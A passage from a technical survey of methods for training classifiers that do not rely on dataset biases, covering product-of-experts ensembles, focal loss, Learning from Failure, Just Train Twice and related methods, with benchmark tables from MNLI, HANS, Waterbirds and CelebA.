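| Product | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 | 39.93 | 67.92 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 | 48.69 | 64.00 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 | 52.05 | 66.15 |
| Ordinary, with random digits in training | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 | – | – |

The HANS column is for BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters in its base version. The last row is an upper limit for the synthetic tests because its training data had no bias to learn.

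The product recovered most of the lost accuracy on Indicator and Excluder. It also lowered accuracy on test data that still had the bias, from 86.49% to 81.32% on Indicator. Some loss is unavoidable because the digit helps predict the label in that data.

Reweighting did poorly on Excluder because it gave nearly every example the same weight. The biased model can rule out one label but can't distinguish between the other two, so in 97% of the pairs it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.485, which results in a weight of about 0.52. The other 3% get a weight of 0.97 but make up less than 6% of the total weight, so the main model can lower its loss by learning the exclusion rule. In the product, $b$ has already excluded the unlikely label, so learning the rule does not help $f$. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a small number of examples free of the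 bias.

### When the bias is more reliable on some inputs

The plain product was about 4 points worse than learned-mixin on Dependent, and on VQA-CP it was barely better than ordinary training. Dependent violates the independence assumption, which explains the result there. The final digit is part of $x^{-b}$ and shows whether the first digit is reliable, so the two parts of the input are related even among examples with the same label.

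The biased model doesn't receive the final digit. Averaged over reliable and random cases, the first digit matches the label 79% of the time, so $b$ gives a probability of about 0.79 to the label it indicates. When the final digit is 1, this is far too high. The main model does receive the final digit, so it can lower the ensemble's loss by cancelling $b$'s error. If the sentences gave no clue to the label, $f$ would have to give the indicated label a probability of only 6% for the product to be one third for each label.

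This correction is harmful once $b$ is removed. When the final digit was 1, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the random digit would give it 33%, so the main model had learned to treat the digit as evidence against that label.

Learned-mixin addresses this by varying the biased model's influence from one example to the next:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log f + g(x)\,\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

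Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a weight vector learned with the rest of the model. The formula keeps $g$ positive, so the ensemble can't reverse the bias. Setting $g = 1$ gives the plain product, and $g = 0$ gives ordinary training. On Dependent, the network learned to set $g$ to 0.00 when the first digit was random and to about 1.91 when it was reliable. In the random cases, the average probability of the indicated label was 34.5%, close to the correct 33%.

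The gain was largest on VQA-CP, where how well the question type predicts the answer varies between types and even more between individual questions. The typical answer to questions beginning "Is this a" is "no". $g$ was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "no" was correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which can't be answered "no". Across the test set, $g$ had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the biased model's expected accuracy.

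Learned-mixin can fail in a different way. The network may set $g$ near zero on every example and learn the bias in $f$ as usual. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $g = 0$ the distribution is uniform and the entropy is at its maximum. For $b = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ it falls from 1.10 at $g = 0$ to 0.90 at $g = 1$ and 0.59 at $g = 2$, so the penalty favours a larger role for the biased model.

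The penalty was needed to improve on ordinary training on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain added sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. The biased model picked out sentences that shared words with the question. Ordinary training had an F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, of 42.54. Without the penalty, the average $g$ was 0.13 and F1 was 42.25. With it, the average $g$ was 5.16 and F1 was 51.84. On normal passages, F1 fell from 80.61 to 75.94.

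Part of that gain came from knowledge of the test set. The added sentences never contain pronouns or numbers from the question, so Clark and colleagues built a biased model that ignored such words. Without this change to the biased model, the score was 48.30.

They also chose the penalty's strength on the test sets, because they had no other data with a suitable change in the bias. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Someone without bias-conflicting data would have little basis for choosing within this 400-fold range, so the last learned-mixin row in the table is an optimistic estimate. The 48.69% on VQA-CP was obtained without the penalty, so this choice did not affect it.

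### HANS results by group

Average accuracy on HANS is a poor guide to how biased a model is, because a model that always answers "entailed" scores 50%. An appendix to *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reports accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs in each of the test set's three subsets. Averaging over the subsets gives the following percentages for BERT:

| Training method | Entailed | Not entailed | Overall |
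|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Product | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.2 |

Reweighting has the best overall score, but the product has the best accuracy on its worse group, 64.7% compared with 60.6%. Learned-mixin scores only slightly lower than the product overall, but its accuracy on each group is almost the same as with ordinary training. Even with the penalty, it misclassifies most non-entailed pairs.

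The product raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by about 45 points but lowered it on entailed pairs by about 34. On the subset where the hypothesis only rearranges words from the premise, accuracy on entailed pairs dropped from 96.30% to 53.67%, and average accuracy across the two groups was lower than under ordinary training.

The product's overall accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 71.5% over eight runs, so the 1.3-point difference from reweighting means little.

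### Residual fitting and debiased focal loss

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the product from a different direction at about the same time. Their method, DRiFt, first trains a biased classifier and then trains the main model to supply whatever its scores lack. It adds the two models' logits and applies the usual loss to the sum. Because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, this is the same ensemble. Written as an objective to maximise, it is

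$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\log f_y - \log \sum_k b_k f_k\Big]$$

up to a constant. The first term is ordinary training. The second penalises $f$ for putting its probability on the same classes as $b$.

He et al. compared three biased models on inference tasks. One received only the hypothesis, another received the words of both sentences without their order, and the third received hand-picked features such as word overlap and negation. On the HANS "constituent" subset, where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, BERT's F1 score for non-entailed pairs rose from 11.9 to 40.8 with the hypothesis-only model and to 61.0 with the hand-picked features, which describe word overlap directly.

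A biased model that captures too much can remove useful information. Words carry a good deal of meaning even without their order, and a classifier given only the unordered words of both sentences reached 66.1% on MNLI. With this classifier as $b$, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 82.1%. A much simpler main model that also ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because it could learn little beyond what $b$ already covered.

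Discarding every example that $b$ classifies correctly lowered accuracy far more than the product did. With the hand-picked features, it reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7%, compared with 81.7% for DRiFt. But the product can also fail when all the training data are bias-aligned. If $b$ predicts every label with certainty, the gradient is zero on every example and the main model learns nothing. He et al. conclude that removing such a bias requires additional data.

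Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, compared the product with debiased focal loss, which uses $b$ only to weight the examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(1 - b_{y_i}\big)^{\gamma} \log f_{y_i}$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training and $\gamma = 1$ gives the reweighting of Clark and colleagues. The default is $\gamma = 2$. For the three-class example in which $f$ is still uniform, the gradients on the correct logit are:

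| $b$'s probability for the correct class | Ordinary | Product | Reweighting | Focal, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | −0.67 | −0.95 | −0.63 | −0.60 |

Focal loss almost eliminates the influence of examples that $b$ gets right. Unlike the product of experts, it never gives an example more influence than ordinary training would, and it doesn't penalize the particular wrong answer that the bias favors more heavily.

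Neither the product nor focal loss was consistently better. On HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 61.9% for ordinary training, 66.3% for the product and 69.3% for focal loss. They reached 72.0% by choosing $\gamma$ on HANS itself, which they did only to match how Clark and colleagues had tuned their penalty. The product did better on a fact-checking test in which each claim appears equally often with each label, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. It scored 66.3%, compared with 64.0% for focal loss and 56.5% for ordinary training.

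The two losses sometimes differed greatly in how much they lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. With InferSent, an older and weaker sentence model, they performed almost equally on the hard part of SNLI, another inference dataset. This part contains the examples that a classifier gets wrong when it receives only the hypothesis. The product raised accuracy there from 68.9% to 73.7%, and focal loss raised it to 73.1%. On the full test set, the product lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 80.4%, while focal loss lowered it to 73.5%.

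Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train $b$ and $f$ at the same time instead of in two stages. When the models share an encoder, which turns sentences into vectors, the biased model's own loss does not update the encoder, because that would train it to represent the bias.

Their results also show that a biased model protects only against the bias it captures. With a hypothesis-only $b$, the product improved accuracy on hard MNLI pairs from 77.6% to 79.2%, but HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below ordinary training. Multiplying in a second biased model based on word overlap gave 78.6% on the hard MNLI pairs and 68.0% on HANS. This works when researchers know of both biases, but a bias they haven't identified has no biased model and stays in $f$.

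### Biased models for unnamed biases

Researchers can train a biased model without first describing the bias. If networks tend to learn the bias before the core feature, a model that can't learn much should learn mainly the bias. Researchers have limited what the model learns by making it small or by training it on little data.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used a two-layer version of BERT with about 4 million parameters as $b$. They trained it on all of MNLI, then trained BERT-base in a product with it. The small model reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs, so it had evidently learned to equate shared words with entailment.

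To find out what else the small model had learned, the researchers examined the 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong. In 46% of them it had answered "contradiction", nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 51% it had wrongly predicted "entailment", mostly for pairs that shared at least five words. Both biases had already been identified by hand. This is good evidence that a small model can find known biases, though the researchers were looking for these two and note that there could be others.

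Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, instead kept the architecture of the main model and limited the data. They first tested the idea by adding an artificial bias to MNLI. They appended a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the pairs, and the number matched the label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on a test set where the number always matched the label and fell almost to 0% on one where it never did.

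But stopping training early did not produce a good biased model. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of BERT's predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. Training with such a $b$ in the product is close to ordinary training. Three passes over 2,000 examples gave much more confident predictions. Utama and colleagues therefore train $b$ for several passes on a small random sample and then apply it to the rest of the training data.

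A model like this can reduce the influence of too many examples, because it may capture several biases at once. To counter this, they use annealing, which raises the probabilities of the biased model $b$ to a power $\alpha$, rescales them, and lowers $\alpha$ from 1 towards a chosen minimum during training. At $\alpha = 0$, $b$'s predictions would be uniform and training would be ordinary. Sanh and colleagues pursue the same goal by adding the main model's ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the loss of the product.

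The table compares these options with the hand-made biased model of Clark and colleagues. All results are accuracies in percent from 2019 and 2020, with BERT-base as the main model.

| Biased model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Hand-made word-overlap features | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| BERT-base trained on 2,000 pairs | 80.7 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
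| The same, with annealing | 81.9 | 88.4 | 47.1 |
| Two-layer BERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| The same, with ordinary loss added | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

Both automatic methods doubled accuracy on the non-entailed pairs without a description of the bias. The hand-made model did better on the worse group and lost less accuracy on MNLI. Annealing and the added loss recovered some MNLI accuracy but brought back some of the bias.

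Whether an automatic biased model works as well as a hand-made one depends on the task. On the fact-checking test, using the two-layer BERT as the biased model raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, about half the gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues obtained with a model that received only the claim. On a paraphrase detection test, the automatic version was better at recognising pairs that are not paraphrases. Ordinary training had an F1 score of 17.6 for these pairs. With the product, Utama and colleagues measured 61.2 using a biased model built from prior knowledge and 69.4 using one trained on little data. But the automatic version lowered the F1 score for true paraphrases from 48.7 to 44.1, while the model built from prior knowledge raised it slightly.

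A third option is to train a small and a large model together as an ensemble, as in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020). The small model is meant to learn the simple patterns while the large one learns the rest. An extension handles patterns that only rule out obviously wrong answers, like those in the Excluder dataset.

### How weak the biased model has to be

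The size of the biased model controls how much the main model unlearns. Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with biased models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the biased model grew, the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose at first, while its MNLI accuracy fell slowly and then steeply. With the largest biased model, the main model classified 97% of the non-entailed pairs correctly.

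They describe this as better generalisation at the expense of accuracy on the original data, but the model had mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. It was right on only 3% of the entailed pairs, which makes its average on HANS 50%, the same as guessing. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below the 33% expected from random answers.

This happens because a larger $b$ is right and confident on more examples, which then contribute almost nothing to training. Its confident errors dominate the remaining training signal, and they continue to produce large gradients even after the main model has learned the correct answer. In a two-class task where $b$ has a score of −5 for the correct class, the main model needs a score of +5 to bring the ensemble to 50%. At that point the gradient is still −0.5, while in ordinary training it would be −0.007. If the confident errors share a surface feature, such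 as word overlap without entailment, the main model can lower the loss by reversing the bias.

A larger $b$ also learns more of the core feature, so the product discourages the main model from using that feature too. The argument holds only if $b$ predicts from the bias alone, which corresponds to the independence assumption in the derivation from Bayes' rule. Training a small model doesn't guarantee this.

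An ordinary validation set would have revealed the collapse with the largest model, since MNLI accuracy fell below chance. It is less useful for choosing among the smaller models, where MNLI accuracy declines only slightly while accuracy on the bias-conflicting pairs improves. Choosing by validation accuracy alone would therefore favour the model with the least debiasing.

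## Reweighting examples by a biased model's errors

Like the product of experts, reweighting can work without a description of the bias. Clark and colleagues took their example weights from a model built to rely on a known bias, while Learning from Failure (2020) and Just Train Twice (2021) take them from the mistakes of a standard network.

### When a bias does harm

Nam and colleagues first tested whether a network always picks up a bias in its data. They trained one network to read the digits in ten-colour Colored MNIST, where 99% of the images have the colour matched to their digit. They trained another to name the colours, which makes the digit the spurious attribute. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in which each type of object usually has its own type of image corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets where the two attributes are unrelated.

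| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Biased training data | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | corruption | object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

Each digit has its own colour, so the two attributes predict each other equally well. Yet the bias roughly halved accuracy at predicting digits but had no effect on accuracy at predicting colours. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased test data and benign if it doesn't. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when it is easier to learn than the target.

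The paper has no separate measure of ease of learning, so the argument would be somewhat circular if it relied on the accuracies alone. The loss curves support it better. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned images fell quickly to zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and only later began to fall. Under a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

### Learning from Failure

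Learning from Failure trains a biased model $f_B$ and a main model $f_D$ side by side on the same batches of data. The biased model uses generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which replaces the usual loss $-\log p$ with

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into the usual loss. Differentiating it gives

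$$\nabla\,\text{GCE} = -p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla p = p^q \cdot \nabla(-\log p)$$

so GCE multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an example with $p = 0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p = 0.1$. Under the usual loss, the gradient on the correct logit has size $1 - p$, so the example at 0.1 would pull nine times as hard as the one at 0.9. Under GCE it pulls only about twice as hard. Aligned examples are far more numerous and the network fits them early, so they dominate its training.

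Zhang and Sabuncu designed this loss in 2018 to make networks less sensitive to wrong labels. Nam and colleagues use it to keep the biased model from fitting the examples that contradict the bias.

The main model uses the usual loss, written CE for cross-entropy, and multiplies it for each example by the weight

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B)}{\text{CE}(f_B) + \text{CE}(f_D)}$$

Suppose the biased model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class of an aligned example, and the main model assigns 0.60. The losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.09. For a conflicting example with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20, and the weight is 0.71. If the main model then learns this example and raises its probability to 0.95, the weight increases to 0.98, even though the main model's loss on the example is now small.

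The next table shows the 2020 results as percent accuracy on unbiased test sets. Of the three methods, only Group DRO used group labels.

| Aligned share | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Learning from Failure | MNIST, group DRO | CIFAR, ordinary | CIFAR, Learning from Failure | CIFAR, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 30.2 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
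| 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 22.7 | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

Learning from Failure beat group DRO in every row of a table of scores averaged over all groups. Averaging favours it somewhat, because group DRO aims to improve the worst group. On CelebA, group DRO was more accurate on bias-conflicting faces. When the task was hair colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on these faces from 52.5% to 81.2%, while group DRO reached 83.4%. When the task was to detect heavy makeup, Learning from Failure raised it only from 33.8% to 45.5%, while group DRO reached 50.2%.

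The whole gain depends on GCE. When Nam and colleagues repeated the 99% experiment with a biased model trained with the usual loss, the main model's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training. This biased model had learned some of the digits as well as the colours, so it classified about half of the conflicting images correctly. The biased model trained with GCE did little better than random guessing on those images.

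### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped both the special loss and the joint training. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for $T$ epochs (passes over the training data), stopping before it fits everything.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with ERM on data in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

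The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

which is ordinary training when $\lambda = 1$.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language datasets, MNLI and CivilComments. In MNLI, the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic group. Each cell gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

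| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

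On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It closed about half of the gap on MNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is weak evidence because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO there. All these scores depend on settings that the researchers chose with a group-labelled validation set.

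### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used group labels, which the algorithm did not have, to check which examples end up in the error set. They measured what fraction of the group on which ERM was least accurate was in the error set (recall) and what fraction of the error set came from that group (precision).

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
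| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The error set has high recall but low precision. In Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' figures imply an error set of about 260 images, including 49 waterbirds on land, about 70 landbirds on water and about 135 waterbirds on water. More than half of the set is therefore bias-aligned. In CelebA, about three quarters of the error set is blond women, who are also bias-aligned.

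This is probably because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images and blond people 15%, so a briefly trained network often misses these labels whatever the spurious attribute. Upweighting images with these labels helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, which suggests that Just Train Twice works partly by balancing the labels. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

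The length of the first run affects this mix. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and shorter or longer runs gave worse results. If the network fits all its training data, the error set is empty.

Frequently updating the selection also does harm. CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. During its training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in that fraction swung between 1% and 10%. Updating the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, but updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly better than never updating it.

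### Mislabelled examples

A biased model has a high loss on a camel in a forest because most camels in its training data are in deserts. Its loss is equally high on a desert camel mislabelled as a horse. Both methods upweight the two images equally, although the main model should learn only from the first. If 1% of the images are bias-conflicting and 10% receive a label chosen at random from ten classes, wrong labels outnumber bias-conflicting examples about nine to one.

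Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added random labels to the usual benchmarks and ran three reweighting methods with their published settings. As the share of random labels grew, Learning from Failure and a method that adds feature swapping to it began to perform worse than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, as did Just Train Twice on Waterbirds.

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) describes an extreme case in which the only apparent exceptions to the bias are mislabelled images. In its version of Colored MNIST, all images of a given digit have the same colour, and 1% of the images get random labels. One method reached its best test accuracy at the start of training, before it had given the mislabelled images much extra weight.

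Removing mislabelled examples first doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithms that do this assume that hard examples are mislabelled, so they discard bias-conflicting examples too. In one of Ahn and Yun's tests, nearly all the methods removed almost all of about 5,000 mislabelled images, but also many of the bias-conflicting ones. The methods kept the bias-conflicting images only when Ahn and Yun multiplied the weight of those images by 50 beforehand, which requires knowing which images conflict with the bias.

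Ahn and Yun fix this by finding the conflicting examples without looking at their labels. They first train a biased model only on examples with a low loss, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled. They then measure the entropy of its prediction for every image. The mislabelled camel in the desert should still get a confident prediction of "camel", and so a low entropy. Finally, they train the main model on images sampled in proportion to their entropy, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

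Reweighting raised unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST from 39.2% under ordinary training to 91.8%, with 1% conflicting images and 10% random labels. The gain was smaller on Biased Action Recognition (BAR), from 54.4% to 62.3%. Nam and colleagues built BAR from photos of six actions, such as climbing and fishing. Its training images show each action in its typical place, and its test images show the action elsewhere.

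The method assumes that the biased model is unsure about conflicting images. Ahn and Yun's histograms support this on their data, but it may not hold in general. A model that relied entirely on the background could be just as confident about a camel in a forest, but wrong.

### Biased models that memorise the exceptions

A biased model trained on the full dataset eventually fits the conflicting examples too, because they appear in every epoch. According to *Echoes* (2023), this happens to Learning from Failure's biased model by the end of training, despite GCE, and its loss is then as low on conflicting examples as on aligned ones. If the biased and debiased models both give a conflicting example's label a probability of 0.95, the example's weight is only 0.5.

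Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured the damage by comparing this biased model, trained with GCE, with one trained on the spurious attribute's true labels. Conflicting images made up 1% of the training data. The GCE model did better on unbiased test data, which means it was less biased. It also separated the weights of aligned and conflicting images less clearly, and the resulting main model was less accurate. The few conflicting images had acted as noise for a model meant to learn the bias.

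Their repair, BiasEnsemble, removes those images before training the biased model:

1. Train several networks (five, for example) with GCE for a few steps each, from different random starting weights.
2. Let each network flag the training images to whose label it gives a probability below a chosen threshold.
3. Discard the images that most of the networks flag, and train the biased model on the rest.
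4. Use this biased model to weight all the images for the main model, including the discarded ones.

A vote helps because a single bias can consist of several visual cues. On a portrait dataset where gender was the spurious attribute, heatmaps showed that one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle. A single network's selections varied a great deal from run to run. Averaging several biased models trained on the full data did not work as well, since each still learned from the conflicting images. Lee and colleagues report consistent gains from adding the selection step to Learning from Failure and to feature swapping.

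Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, try to undo memorisation during training. They train two biased models together. Both models learn from an example if both are confident in its label, and both skip it if neither is. If only one is confident, that model has probably memorised a conflicting example, so it takes a gradient step in the opposite direction to forget it. Zhao and colleagues then average each example's score over many epochs. This avoids having to choose when to stop, since the scores separate conflicting from aligned examples early in training but may not do so at the end.

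Kim and colleagues (2022) use a committee of many biased models to weight examples. According to *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025), each member trains on its own random sample of the data, and an example's weight grows with the number of members that misclassify it. A member can't memorise an example missing from its sample. On ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photos that standard networks tend to get wrong, the committee raised accuracy from 30.3% to 36.0%.

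Ciranni and colleagues go further and train the biased model only on generated images, so it has no real conflicting image to memorise. They generate the images for each class with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Because at least 95% of the real images used to train the diffusion model are aligned, the generated images also show the bias, which two annotators confirmed by inspecting them.

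The method has two versions. The joint version puts this model, frozen, into Learning from Failure in place of $f_B$. The two-step version marks a real image as conflicting if the model misclassifies it with an unusually high loss, then runs group DRO with these guesses as group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, average accuracy for BAR, and accuracy on conflicting images for BFFHQ. BFFHQ is a portrait dataset in which the task is to tell young from old, gender is the spurious attribute, and 99.5% of the training images are aligned.

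| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| Diffusing DeBias, joint | 91.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Diffusing DeBias, two-step | 90.8 | 74.7 | 70.4 |

On Waterbirds, both versions roughly matched group DRO trained with real group labels, which scored 91.4%. A separate test on the same dataset gave 86.3% with 100 generated pictures per class, 89.1% with 1,000 and 90.8% with 2,000. The main results also include the 90.8% figure, so it seems to come from 2,000 pictures per class, although the paper lists 1,000 for all the main results.

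Ciranni and colleagues report that the biased model separates aligned from conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these figures cover all the images, the model does worse than calling every image aligned, which would score 95% and 99.5%. The model must then be flagging many aligned images as conflicting, which may be why the two-step version did better on BFFHQ with the high-loss condition than when it counted every misclassified image as conflicting.

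The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ's 19,200 images took about 14 hours on one data-centre graphics card, even at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. A model trained on a very small dataset may generate images too poor to use.

### Too few conflicting examples

Even if the biased model identified every conflicting example, the main model would still have very few to learn from. Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, and upweighting them adds no new ones. The benefit of upweighting can also fade during training. When Zhao and colleagues used fixed weights to balance aligned and conflicting examples, accuracy on unbiased data rose sharply in the first few epochs, then declined as the model gradually became biased again. Their method instead adjusts the balance throughout training, according to how much each kind of example contributes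 to the gradient.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) creates additional conflicting examples inside the network. One encoder learns a vector $z_i$ for the core feature, another learns a vector $z_b$ for the spurious attribute, and example weights separate the two roles. After some training, the method randomly swaps the $z_b$ vectors between images. An image of a gull over the sea may then get the background vector from an image of a sparrow in a forest but keep the label "waterbird". Since most images are aligned, most of the new combinations draw on the many different birds and backgrounds in the aligned images.

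This works only if the two encoders separate the bird from the background. Zhao and colleagues caution that this separation may fail in complex scenes. If $z_b$ also contained part of the bird, the swap would attach the wrong label to that part.

Another option is to reduce the number of aligned examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) keeps only 10% of the training data and then uses ordinary training on that subset. For Waterbirds, the subset is about 480 images. The dataset has 240 conflicting images, so if the subset included all of them, they would make up half of it.

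To choose the images, the method trains two models. The first is a biased model that reweights every example after each epoch by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with four times that loss gets 0.02, so the biased model concentrates more and more on examples that already have low loss. A second model then trains in a product of experts with the frozen biased model, which pushes the second model towards the core feature. Each image gets two scores, its average loss over all epochs under each model. A conflicting image can still have a high average under the biased model even if that model memorises it late in training.

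The algorithm sorts the images into two clusters by their losses under the biased model. It draws first from the high-loss cluster, where most of the conflicting images should be. It then fills the remaining places with images from the low-loss cluster, chosen so that their core features range from easy to hard.

Ordinary training on this tenth of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on a version of Colored MNIST. Training on all the data with balanced classes gave 81.2% and 56.6%, and a random tenth gave 62.2% and 1.8%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A much simpler method, keeping the images with the largest early prediction errors, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 52.7% on Colored MNIST.

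However, the selection does not filter out mislabelled images. They also have a high loss under the biased model, and the algorithm picks from the high-loss cluster at random. With only a tenth of the data left, each mislabelled image it picks would make up ten times as large a share of the training set as before.

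## Pseudo-attributes from clusters of features

Another family of methods starts with an example's features rather than its loss. These features are the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. If examples of one group have similar features, a clustering algorithm can find the groups without group labels. An example's cluster then serves as its pseudo-attribute, a guess at the value of the spurious attribute.

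### Why groups can form clusters

In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) trained a network to classify hair colour in CelebA and plotted its features. They gave it no gender labels, but images of people with the same gender and hair colour still lay close together.

There is a reason to expect this whenever a model does much worse on one group than on another. Sohoni et al. (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, argue from the gap itself. The final layer receives only the features, so if blond men and blond women had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. For two groups $a$ and $a'$ with the same label,

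$$|\text{acc}_a - \text{acc}_{a'}| \le \text{TV}(P_a, P_{a'})$$

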